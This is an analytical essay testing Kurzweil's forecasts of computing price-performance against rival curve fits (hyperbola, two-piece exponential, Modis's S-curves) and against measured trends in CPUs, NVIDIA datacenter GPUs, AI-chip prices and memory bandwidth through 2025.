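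The most famous forecast from a hyperbola was that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, a cybernetics researcher, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot made it in 1960 by fitting the curve to 24 population estimates covering two thousand years. They reasoned that people, unlike other animals, cooperate better as their numbers grow, so a larger population grows at a faster rate. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the curve tracked the real population remarkably well until about 1993, after which the population fell below it. The Slovenian article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* gives the current population as about 8.3 billion. It also quotes the mathematician and biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that the population's growth rate peaked in the early 1960s,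 just as the forecast came out. The curve's good fit to two thousand years of estimates did not show that the cause of the growth was about to change.

A trend that looks exponential on a chart can also be hyperbolic in time. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis fits an exponential to 28 milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet. Kurzweil used an earlier version of this data in his book. On Modis's fit, each milestone brings roughly twice as much change as the last, and the wait for the next is roughly half as long. The waits add up to a finite time, so the curve is exponential in the number of milestones but hyperbolic in years, and it would have produced infinite change by about 2023. Modis presents this as a reason to prefer an S-curve, which puts the next milestone in 2033.

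Kurzweil also objects to such extrapolations. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he answers critics who had extended a log-log chart from his book. He says that one may extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear, and even then only after checking that the technologies to sustain the trend exist and will not saturate. By his own rule, a forecast for 2049 needs support from the engineering as well as from the fitted formula.

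### Six long series

Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer, Jessika Trancik and John Paul Gonzales used a statistical test to choose between these curves in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used data that H. Koh and Christopher Magee published in 2006. For each of three functions (storing information, transmitting it and calculating with it), the data include one series for performance and one for performance per dollar. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. The storage series run from punched cards to optical disks, and the calculation series from mechanical calculators to supercomputers.

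Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, which assumes exponential growth at a constant rate. Nagy and colleagues found that the data violated two assumptions of this method. The trends were curved, and the errors were correlated, so a point above the line tended to have neighbours above it too. They replaced the straight line with a flexible family of curves and allowed for correlated errors. The equation d*W*/d*t* = *W*^*a* produces the same family of curves, so in effect they estimated *a*.

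In all six series, the estimate of *a* was above 1 by a statistically significant amount, which indicates faster-than-exponential growth. Each fitted curve reaches infinity at a specific date, but the margins of error on these dates are too wide for them to be meaningful.

The appendix to the study offers a possible mechanism in which each innovation depends on many separate steps and arrives only when the slowest is complete. If the time a step can take has a firm upper limit, performance follows a hyperbola. If very long delays are possible but rare, performance grows exponentially, and if they are common, it grows more slowly.

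The hyperbola was not the only curve to fit better than the exponential. Nagy and colleagues also fitted Kurzweil's double exponential and a two-piece exponential, in which the growth rate changes once. They compared the fits with a score that penalises extra parameters. The two-piece exponential did better than the hyperbola on five of the six series, and the hyperbola did better than the double exponential on four. But the differences were so small that the team declined to rank the three curves.

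This result gives Kurzweil only limited support. He is right that a constant doubling time does not fit the whole record. But a plain exponential would also fail to fit a century of growth that jumped once, in the 1940s, and then stayed steady, and Nordhaus found just such a jump. He also found that the doubling time lengthened for four decades after the war. Kurzweil's argument requires growth to still be accelerating, and six series that span the 1940s cannot establish whether it is. Nagy and colleagues warn that if we allow two trends, we cannot rule out a third, and that a good fit to past data is an unreliable guide to the future.

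### The same past, different futures

The choice of curve matters because their forecasts are far apart. By Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 bought 10^−5 calculations per second in 1900, about 1.2 in 1950 and 2.5 billion in 2000. A hyperbola can pass through all three points, and so can a two-piece exponential that changes pace in 1950. But a plain exponential that matches the values for 1900 and 2000 is about 140 times too high in 1950.

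| Curve through the same three points | $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second | $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Two-piece exponential | 2035 | 2089 |
| Double exponential (Kurzweil's formula) | 2023 | 2049 |
| Hyperbola | 2017 | 2030 |

Between 1900 and 2000, the hyperbola stays within a factor of two of Kurzweil's formula, and the two-piece exponential stays within about a factor of five. Price-performance in the formula grows by a factor of 250 trillion over the same period. The curves would be very hard to tell apart on a chart covering that range, especially as estimates for individual early machines differ by up to a factor of three. Yet the dates at which the curves reach the capacity of the human race are almost sixty years apart, and the hyperbola reaches infinity in 2039, before Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

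The forecasts diverge because the curves differ mainly in how fast the growth rate changes. Over a period with data at both ends, each curve has to fit those data, which leaves only a small error in the middle. Beyond the last data point, no data constrain the curves, and the difference in growth rates compounds with every doubling. More data from the 1930s would help very little in choosing between the curves, but accurate data from after 2000 help a great deal because the three curves in the table are already many orders of magnitude apart by 2023.

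### Modis and the S-curve

All the curves so far rise for ever. Modis argues that no real growth does, and that every exponential is the early part of an S-curve. The simplest S-curve is the logistic, in which the rate of growth depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much is left:

d*X*/d*t* = *αX*(1 − *X*/*M*)

*M* is the ceiling and *α* sets the steepness. The solution is:

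*X* = *M*/(1 + e^(−*α*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *t*₀ is the date at which growth is halfway to the ceiling. Rabbits in a fenced field behave like this. While they are few, their number grows exponentially, and as the grass runs short, growth slows to nothing.

Long before *t*₀, the logistic is almost identical to an exponential. When the logistic has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by a fraction *p*/(1 − *p*). The difference is 11% at 10% of the ceiling and a third at 25%, and at the halfway point the exponential is twice as high. Modis thinks most people would notice a difference of 15%, which occurs at 13% of the ceiling. By that threshold, a trend that still looks exponential has reached less than 13% of its ceiling and has room to grow at least sevenfold.

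The arithmetic is correct, but 13% is an upper limit on how far growth has come toward its ceiling. It doesn't show that a ceiling is near, because a trend at a millionth of its ceiling also looks exponential. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis adds a lower limit. He argues that a process below about 10% of its ceiling cannot yet have a serious impact on society, just as a seedling below a tenth of a tree's height is still vulnerable to rabbits. Kurzweil says computing is reaching the "knee" where its impact becomes explosive, so Modis concludes that it must be between 10% and 13% of its ceiling, with a seven- to tenfold increase left.

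The conclusion depends on the seedling comparison, and computing is a clear counterexample. Computers were already changing work and communication in 2005, when Kurzweil placed technology just at the knee of the curve. By his figures, price-performance rose about 11,200-fold from 2005 to 2023, so its 2005 level was less than 0.01% of its ceiling, whatever that ceiling is.

The 13% threshold also requires better data than the history of computing provides. If two estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three, a curve could get two-thirds of the way to its ceiling before it differed from the exponential by more than the uncertainty in the data. This is also a problem for Kurzweil, because a smooth line on his chart does not prove that the ceiling is far away.

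### How the ceilings turned out

Modis deserves credit for making forecasts definite enough to check, and some of them did well. He fitted an S-curve to American AIDS deaths up to 1988, and it levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. Deaths followed the curve to its ceiling by about 1995, then fell as treatments improved.

He did much worse on transistors. In 2012 Modis expected three more generations of chips. Because he expected growth to slow, he put the remaining increase at less than 2³, or eightfold, and drew a curve that levels off by the late 2020s. He took Poulson, an Intel processor due that year, as evidence that the slowdown had begun. Poulson has 3.1 billion transistors, so eight times as many would be about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max processor of 2023 has 92 billion, 30 times as many as Poulson in eleven years, or a doubling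 about every 27 months. The comparison somewhat favors the trend because Apple's chip includes a large graphics processor, but no reasonable adjustment would bring its count below 25 billion.

Modis's ceilings for internet users were also too low. He put them at 72% of the population in the United States, about 67% in the European Union and, within ten years, 33% in the rest of the world. The UN's International Telecommunication Union estimated that 6 billion people, about three-quarters of humanity, were online in 2025. Even if everyone in the United States and the EU were online, reaching that total would require about 70% of everyone else to be online too. Modis did expect another wave of growth in Africa, China and India, but only after about a decade of slow growth. The share of people online must eventually level off, as his curve did, because it can't exceed 100%.

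His treatment of world population suggests why the ceiling heights are so unreliable. An S-curve fitted to the years from 1900 to 2009 levels off during this century. Another, fitted to the past two thousand years, levels off around 2700 at 1.75 trillion people, with an uncertainty of up to 75%. While growth is still close to exponential, the data contain almost no information about the ceiling, so the estimate depends largely on which period the forecaster chooses.

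### New technologies and the envelope

Kurzweil answered Modis in *Singularity Hypotheses*, complaining that Modis had taken the point about S-curves from Kurzweil's own book and used it against him. In Kurzweil's theory, a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off, as transistors did when engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further. Transistors per chip therefore measure only one technology, and a limit on them would not limit calculations per second per dollar. He also rejects the number of internet users as a basic measure of communication and would count bits instead. GDP, car accidents and AIDS, which Modis also discusses, are not information technologies.

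This reply is partly fair. Modis did test the wrong quantities, and Kurzweil never claimed that every exponential lasts forever. But the succession has worked only four times, which does not guarantee a fifth. In 2001 Kurzweil argued for expecting one because the resources behind technological progress, unlike a rabbit population's supply of grass, are "relatively unbounded". Each generation of tools helps to build the next, he argued, and human ingenuity keeps supplying new options. That explains why people keep looking for a successor, but whether they find a cheaper one depends on physics and engineering, and the curve contains no information about either.

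Modis had anticipated the succession argument. He accepts that S-curves follow one another, but holds that together they form a larger S-curve, which he calls an envelope, and that this saturates too. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases the waves added up to one large S-curve. Modis also expects slow growth between waves, and in 2012 he predicted a lull of about twenty years for microchips.

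He proposes a way to estimate how complete an envelope is. Its waves are largest and last longest around the midpoint, then become smaller and shorter towards the end. If the life of each new product is down to 30% of the longest, the envelope is about 87% complete. He applied this to the intervals between versions of Microsoft Windows and concluded that the technology would be 69% to 80% exhausted by 2012.

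In Kurzweil's theory, by contrast, each major technology gives way to the next ever more quickly because progress is accelerating. Shorter cycles would therefore fit both theories, but the size of each wave could distinguish them, since Modis expects it to shrink and Kurzweil does not. The history of computing fits neither account well. Relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors replaced one another within about three decades, but integrated circuits have lasted for more than sixty years. The latest cycle is by far the longest, so there is no sign of the faster succession Kurzweil describes, or yet of the shortening that Modis associates with the end of an envelope.

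Kurzweil accepts that computing has an ultimate ceiling but dismisses the envelope as irrelevant, because he calculates from the physics of matter and energy that price-performance could still improve trillions of times. At one doubling every sixteen months, a trillionfold improvement would take about 53 years. If the envelope is that high, it would not stop growth by 2045.

The two sides thus disagree about the ceiling, and past growth is weak evidence about its height. Even with perfect data, the exponential is only 15% above the S-curve when Modis considers the difference noticeable. By then an unchecked exponential would be less than three doublings from the ceiling, or under four years at sixteen months per doubling. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of the singularity, wrote in his comment on Modis's chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* that the critical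 question is what level of computation and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far.

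## Processor speed and price since 2000

Between 2000 and 2023, the doubling time of price-performance for general-purpose processors lengthened to several years, whereas under Kurzweil's formula it should have fallen from 14 months to 11. Manufacturers kept putting more transistors on each chip, but after the mid-2000s smaller transistors barely ran any faster, and most of the later gains came from chips that do a narrower range of work.

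### Dennard scaling

A transistor is a switch. A voltage on its gate lets current flow through a short channel of silicon, from a terminal called the source to another called the drain. A circuit has to charge or discharge whenever it switches, and the power a chip spends on this is roughly:

power ≈ *C* × *V*² × *f*

Here *C* is the capacitance of the circuit (how much charge it holds per volt), *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the clock speed.

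In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues worked out how these quantities change when the voltage and every dimension of a transistor shrink in the same proportion. Suppose a new generation of chips multiplies all lengths by 0.7. A transistor then takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its old area, so about twice as many fit on the chip. Capacitance depends on the area of the gate divided by the thickness of the insulation beneath it, which gives 0.49 ÷ 0.7 = 0.7. The voltage also falls to 0.7 of its old value. Each transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. The formula then gives:

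power per transistor = 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 of its old value

Each transistor uses 49% as much power and takes up 49% as much space as one from the previous generation, so power per unit area stays the same. Designers got twice as many transistors, each 43% faster, on a chip that ran no hotter.

The result depends on the voltage, which enters the formula squared:

| Voltage | Clock speed | Power per transistor | Power per unit area |
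|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0.7 | Rises to 1.43 | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| Unchanged | Rises to 1.43 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.7 | 1.43 |

If the voltage stays the same while the clock speed keeps rising as before, the heat from each square centimetre of chip doubles with every generation, so after five generations it would be more than 30 times as high. If the clock speed also stays the same, the heat still rises by 43% per generation when all the transistors are working.

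### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, but a small current still leaks through when the voltage is below it. At room temperature, the gate voltage of even an ideal transistor must drop by about 60 millivolts to cut this leakage to a tenth. The thermal energy of the electrons sets this figure, so making the transistor smaller doesn't lower it.

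To stay fast at a lower supply voltage, a transistor needs a lower threshold voltage. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, leakage current rises tenfold for every 60 millivolts cut from the threshold, so scaling the threshold by 0.7, from 400 to 280 millivolts, raises leakage a hundredfold. With hundreds of millions of transistors on a chip, leakage became a large part of the total power. Electrons also tunnelled through the insulation under the gate, which by then was only about 1.2 nanometres thick. New insulating materials stopped much of the tunnelling, but no new insulator could lower the 60-millivolt figure.

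Coyle and Hampton date the end of Dennard scaling to about 2004, and clock speeds stalled at around the same time. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a doubling every 2.7 years. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip peaked at 6.2 gigahertz, whereas growth at the earlier rate would have taken it past 600 gigahertz.

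### Cores, specialised chips and shorter numbers

Chip makers first turned to putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. By the power formula, lowering both voltage and clock speed by 20% cuts a core's power to 0.8³, or about half, of its original level. Two slower cores therefore use about as much power as one fast core, and together they do 1.6 times as much work when the work can be divided between them. If a tenth of a program must run in sequence, 16 cores make it only 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

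Graphics processing units (GPUs) take this much further. They were designed to work out the colours of millions of pixels at once, and they turned out to suit neural networks, which consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA, the dominant maker, specialised them. In 2017 it added Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply and add such tables, so they don't speed up programs that do other kinds of work. Each first-generation Tensor Core carried out 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle.

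Processors also calculate faster when numbers are stored in fewer bits. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the number of operations per second. The formats FP64, FP32 and FP16 use 64, 32 and 16 bits per number. FP64 is accurate to about 16 decimal digits and FP16 to about three, and three digits are enough for much of the arithmetic in a neural network.

NVIDIA's own measure of its progress, "Huang's law", named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, relies heavily on shorter numbers. The 2024 version shows a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 chip to 20,000 trillion on the B200. The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit ones, which accounts for a factor of four. Another factor of two comes from skipping multiplications by zero, which works only if at least half the numbers are zero in a regular pattern.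 A further factor of two comes from the B200 having two pieces of silicon instead of one. Without these three factors, the gain is about 66-fold, still a doubling every 16 months. Numbers can't get much shorter, since two more halvings would take them from 4 bits to one.

The B200 has two pieces because the machines that print chip patterns can expose only about 850 square millimetres at a time, and NVIDIA's largest chips had almost reached that size. Designers now join several smaller pieces, often called chiplets, into one processor. Smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect, which saves money. Makers also build in spare cores. The full design of NVIDIA's H100 has 18,432 cores for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but no H100 on sale has more than 16,896 switched on. The buyer of a two-piece processor still pays for both pieces, so joining them raises speed by much more than it raises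 speed per dollar.

Chip stacking is the closest thing so far to the three-dimensional circuits that Kurzweil expected to succeed Moore's law by 2019. NVIDIA has put stacks of memory chips beside its datacenter processors since 2016. Stacking processors is harder because two working layers give off twice as much heat from the same area, and heat from the lower layer has to escape through the upper one.

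### What "2 nm" measures

A process name such as "2 nm" is now a label for a generation of manufacturing, and doesn't measure the gate, the wires or the distance between transistors. Until the 1990s the name roughly matched the length of the gate. In the industry's 2021 roadmap, the "2.1 nm" generation has gates about 14 nanometres long and spaced 45 nanometres apart, and its finest wires are spaced 20 nanometres apart.

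Process names no longer match the physical dimensions of chips, as two NVIDIA chips show. The G80 of 2006 was made on a "90 nm" process and the H100 of 2022 on a "4 nm" one. If every length had shrunk as much as the names, about 500 times as many transistors would fit in the same area. The real increase was about 70-fold, from 1.4 million to 98 million per square millimetre, or a doubling every 2.6 years.

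Silicon's crystal pattern repeats every 0.54 nanometres, so a 14-nanometre gate spans about 26 repeats, and the channel beneath it, around 5 nanometres thick, spans about nine. Tunnelling is a nearer obstacle than the size of atoms. When the gate is shorter than roughly 5 nanometres, electrons tunnel from source to drain even when the transistor is off. Shrinking everything in proportion from 14 nanometres to 5 would raise the density about eightfold, which is three doublings, or about eight years at the pace of the two NVIDIA chips. This is a rough figure for a single layer of silicon transistors. The density limit would hold back price-performance only if better designs, stacking and cheaper manufacturing failed to make up the difference.

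### General-purpose processors

Coyle and Hampton matched the SPEC benchmark scores of general-purpose processors (CPUs) to the chips' prices in 2021 dollars. They estimated separate trends for 2000–2005, 2005–2015 and 2015–2022, and did the same for GPUs from 2006 with a single break in 2015. They give their results as percentages a year, but the figures are really hundredths of a power of ten. Their "25.4%" means that the cost of computing fell by 0.254 powers of ten a year, so price-performance grew by 80% a year. Converted into doubling times of price-performance, their results are:

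| Work done per dollar | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, many integer tasks at once | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| CPU, one integer task | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| CPU, many floating-point tasks at once | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| CPU, one floating-point task | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | none: cost rose 15% a year |
| GPU, FP32 operations | – | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |

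Floating-point tasks, such as weather forecasting, use numbers with fractions, while integer tasks include data compression and chess. The 12.5-year figure is too uncertain to rule out zero growth.

The first column fits Nordhaus's doubling time of 14 months for 1995–2006 well, at least for machines running many tasks at once. After that, growth slowed in every row. Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to about 2015, which is right for the speed of chips running many tasks. But their price-performance figures show an even bigger slowdown after 2005. Since speed on those tasks kept growing at the same rate until 2015, chip prices probably account for much of the earlier slowdown.

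They suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users may have pushed up the price of machines that are good at floating-point work. The pandemic also disrupted supplies, but only after the slowdown had begun. Their sample leans towards high-end servers, and they price a machine with several chips at the full price of each chip, which probably overstates the cost.

The overall rate depends on how much of the world's computing runs on GPUs, which nobody has measured. Coyle and Hampton therefore tried three assumptions, all of which gave combined doubling times for 2015–2022 much longer than 11 months. If GPUs supplied 1% of computing in 2006 and that share grew by 10% a year, the doubling time is about 16 years. If the share grew by 30% a year, it is 3.6 years. With weights taken from the list of the 500 fastest supercomputers, it is 5.1 years.

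### NVIDIA's datacenter chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues found much faster growth by looking only at the chips that do most of the world's AI work. They collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, from the first in 2007 to the B300 of 2025, and fitted an exponential to each measure. Speed doubled every 1.43 years in FP16 and 1.67 years in FP32. In FP64, it doubled every 2.05 years on chips with many 64-bit circuits and every 3.79 years on chips with few.

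Prices also rose, doubling about every five years. Speed per dollar therefore grew by 40.8% a year in FP16 (doubling every two years) and by 31.3% in FP32 (doubling every two and a half years). These figures use launch prices, unadjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 2.5% a year over the period, so the FP16 doubling time in constant dollars is slightly shorter, at about 1.9 years.

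The price data are the weakest part of the study. NVIDIA often announces no official price for its top chips, and large customers negotiate their own. The team found no usable price for about a third of the chips and left them out of the per-dollar estimates.

### What buyers actually paid

Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per inflation-adjusted dollar grew by an average of 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. The estimate uses quarterly figures for 24 kinds of chip, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. The November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gives 49% a year as the current rate.

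Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's new Blackwell generation. Because the data cover so few quarters, the estimated growth rate depends on the method. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, or a doubling every two years. But a longer comparison supports Epoch's figure. After inflation, NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore grew about 37-fold in nine years, again doubling about every 1.7 years.

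Some of the change in Epoch's average came from American export rules rather than engineering. The rules led NVIDIA to sell China a weakened chip, the H20, which delivered about a third of the performance per dollar of the standard H100. In early 2025 the H20 accounted for about a tenth of all spending and lowered the average by about 9%. By the end of the year it had disappeared from the sales data, which helped raise the average.

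### Why the rates differ

Estimates of processor speed depend most on numerical precision. NVIDIA's fastest datacenter chip for 64-bit arithmetic (FP64) is the H100, released in 2022. The company has since used chip space for lower-precision circuits instead, and AMD's best chip in 2025 was about 63 times as fast in FP64 as NVIDIA's best chip that year. Since 2022, NVIDIA's new chips have therefore become slower for climate scientists who need 64-bit arithmetic and faster for AI companies that need 8-bit arithmetic.

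The labels on Del Sozzo and colleagues' data series can be misleading. From 2020, their "FP32" series uses the speed of Tensor Cores in a format called TF32, which keeps only 19 of the 32 bits when multiplying. Their "FP16" series uses FP32 speeds for chips made before 2016, because those chips had no faster way to handle 16-bit numbers.

The switch to shorter number formats and then to Tensor Cores raised FP16 speed about tenfold. This gain can't be repeated, but the fitted trend spreads it over 18 years as if it were steady growth. Removing it lengthens the doubling time of FP16 speed from 1.4 to about 1.9 years.

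Two earlier Epoch AI studies measured ordinary circuits and Tensor Cores separately, across 170 devices from several makers, and found that FP16 speed grew by 36% a year, compared with the 62% found by Del Sozzo and colleagues. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for combining the two because they compete for space on the chip. Combining them is right for describing what AI users gained, but the separate trends are probably a better guide to the future. The estimates are closer for speed per dollar, which grew by 30% a year in both formats in the Epoch studies, against 41% and 31% for Del Sozzo and colleagues.

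Epoch's newer series avoids some of these problems by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each. Doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore doesn't raise a chip's score. The correction isn't perfect, because the B300 is about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones and so still scores higher with 4-bit numbers.

Performance per dollar also depends on which price is used. Epoch prices NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay, which includes NVIDIA's profit margin, but prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. At these prices, Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300. Part of that advantage arises because the TPU's price excludes any profit for Google, so a customer renting the chip from Google would see a smaller advantage.

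Measured rates of improvement also depend on whether a study follows the best chip or the typical one. The FP16 speed of the fastest NVIDIA chip of each year grew by 69% a year, compared with 62% for the whole range. Its price also grew faster, by 23% a year compared with 15%, so its speed per dollar improved two or three percentage points more slowly.

Del Sozzo and colleagues and Epoch use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, while SPEC scores come from timing real programs. Real programs often wait for data from memory, which has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. The AI-chip figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on the performance users got.

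### The case that growth is still accelerating

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that all such estimates are too pessimistic. Its author added one recent point to Kurzweil's chart of the twentieth century, a $270 AMD graphics card that performs 21.4 trillion FP32 operations per second. The author judged this point close enough to the old trend to conclude that the acceleration had lasted 123 years. The author's fitted curve gives a doubling time of 0.93 years for 2023, and Kurzweil's formula gives 0.91.

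On this view, studies of a decade or two find slow growth because they cover a single technology late in its S-curve, and a new technology will return growth to the long-term trend. The essay also claims that, at any time in the past century, a ten-year forecast based on an ordinary exponential would have been too low. By its rough figures, an ordinary exponential would make computing about ten times cheaper by 2030, and the accelerating curve about a thousand times cheaper. Kurzweil's formula gives a factor of about 260.

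The long record gives the argument some support, since all six series in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* grew faster than exponentially. But the claim about past forecasts is false. By Nordhaus's figures, price-performance doubled every 23 months between 1965 and 1975. Someone who extrapolated that rate in 1975 would have expected a 37-fold gain by 1985, but the actual gain was about eightfold. The error would have been much larger in 2005. For CPUs running many integer tasks, the rate of the previous five years implied a gain of about 350-fold over the next decade, while Coyle and Hampton's trend for that decade gives 12-fold. In both cases a plain exponential forecast would have been too high, and an accelerating one would have been higher still.

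A former chip designer who commented on the essay found the same pattern in a list of record-setting machines. Starting in 1997, successive hundredfold gains in performance per dollar took six, nine and eleven years, the last ending with the AMD card. The doubling time therefore rose from 11 months to 16 and then 20, whereas accelerating growth would be expected to shorten it.

The claim that a new technology will take over when an old one slows is harder to test, because its supporters can read any slowdown as the gap between two S-curves. But computing has already switched technologies in a looser sense since 2005, from CPUs to GPUs and then to Tensor Cores, and the measured rates for AI chips include those changes. The changes brought growth back to roughly its old pace. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, estimated in 2008 that the instructions per second a dollar bought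 had grown tenfold every 5.6 years, according to AI Impacts. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, the same as Epoch's current figure for AI chips.

The essay's argument about price is stronger. Price-performance can rise without any improvement in chips if they become cheaper, and NVIDIA's margins in 2023 were very large. One commenter thought competition could increase operations per dollar tenfold. Another replied that the reported margins left out the costs of testing, packaging and research, and that AMD, which made the record-setting card, earned only $0.4 billion in operating income on $23 billion of revenue that year. Even a tenfold gain would equal only slightly more than three doublings, and it could happen only once.

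Computing performance per dollar has grown more slowly since Kurzweil's essay appeared than its curve predicts. His formula implies about an eightfold improvement between early 2023 and the end of 2025, but performance per dollar for the average AI chip in Epoch's data rose about 2.5-fold.

### The forecast for 2023

The formula in Kurzweil's 2005 appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, predicts that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2023. The appendix doesn't specify the kind of calculation, but Kurzweil had neural networks in mind, so counting 8-bit operations is fair. The table below uses prices and speeds from the LessWrong essay and its comments. A reader pointed out there that the essay had labelled ordinary 32-bit speeds as 8-bit.

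| Hardware on sale in 2023 | Type of calculation | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | FP32 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 190 times |
| NVIDIA H100 | 8-bit | 6.5 × 10^13 | 155 times |
| AMD RX 7600 | FP32 | 7.9 × 10^13 | 126 times |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | 8-bit | 4.1 × 10^14 | 24 times |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | 8-bit, skipping zeros | 8.3 × 10^14 | 12 times |

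The forecast was too high on every line. The smallest error, a factor of 12, assumes a gaming card running at its theoretical peak on numbers half of which are zero. The prices also cover only the cards, not the rest of the computer needed to run them.

Kurzweil's own figure lies in the middle of this range. The Google computer at the end of his chart, which he also cites in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, provides 1.3 × 10^14 calculations per second for $1,000, so by his data the forecast was too high by a factor of 77. The chart uses 2023 dollars. If the forecast was in 2005 dollars, its $1,000 equals about $1,560 in 2023 dollars, and the factor falls to about 50.

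Most of the error comes from the assumption that growth would keep speeding up. From 2005 to 2023, the formula implies an increase about 20 times as large as the one Kurzweil reports in his 2024 book. He nevertheless writes in the book that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

The formula reached 1.3 × 10^14 in 2017, so Kurzweil's best machine of 2023 was six years behind it, a smaller miss than the factor of 77 suggests. If price-performance keeps doubling every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2031 or 2032. With Epoch's doubling time of 1.7 years, it will do so around 2034. The delay grows with time because price-performance isn't accelerating as the formula predicts.

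AI Impacts notes that the main text of the 2005 book forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, while the formula in its appendix reaches that level by the end of 2025. Starting from Kurzweil's 2023 figure, a doubling every sixteen months reaches 10^17 around 2036, only a few years later than the main text forecast.

In a later talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil adds a new NVIDIA chip that performs half a trillion calculations per second, apparently again per dollar. This would be nearly four times the Google machine's price-performance, but a twentieth of 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000. The figure would match the B200's 20,000 trillion operations per second at a price of $40,000. If it comes from there, it counts 4-bit operations, including those the chip skips because they involve zeros.

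In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book, Kurzweil also gave a much lower estimate of what human-level intelligence requires, saying he had figured on "about a trillion calculations per second". That is a ten-thousandth of the 10^16 he used for the brain in 2005, and by his own chart, that much computing cost about eight dollars in 2023. He may well be right that 10^16 was too high, but a remark in a radio interview is weak evidence that he has deliberately revised his estimate. The lower figure would mean that $1,000 of hardware reached human level around 2014, if price-performance doubled every sixteen months. It would not make his 2005 forecast of price-performance more accurate, because that forecast did not depend on any assumption about the brain.

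## Limits of memory and storage

A processor can calculate only as fast as memory supplies it with data, and its results must be stored to be useful. Peak speed per dollar, the usual measure for AI chips, reflects neither memory speed nor storage. Since about 2010, memory's speed and its capacity per dollar have both improved far more slowly than arithmetic.

### When a chip waits for data

Bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a processor can read from memory. If the processor reads and calculates at the same time, the slower activity sets the pace:

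time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak speed) and (bytes read ÷ bandwidth)

NVIDIA's H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a set of models for planning AI hardware, calculates that a program must therefore perform about 295 operations for every byte it reads, or the chip will wait for data.

Language models often fall far short of that. A model with 30 billion weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, takes up 60 billion bytes if each weight is stored in two bytes. To produce the next word for one user, the chip reads all 60 billion bytes and does one multiplication and one addition with each weight. The reading takes 18 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.06, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would be no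 faster at this job.

Operators get around the problem by serving many users at once, so that the chip uses each weight many times after reading it once. With about 295 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. But each user's conversation also needs its own working data, which fills the memory and has to be read too. Training reuses each weight much more, so it depends more on arithmetic speed.

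### How fast the gap widens

Del Sozzo and colleagues also measured the memory of NVIDIA's datacenter chips. Their doubling times give the following growth over ten years:

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 1.43 years | 127 times |
| Memory size | 3.29 years | 8.2 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 years | 7.6 times |

After a decade at these rates, a chip has to do about 17 times as many operations per byte read to stay fully used, and it has a fifteenth as much memory per unit of computing speed.

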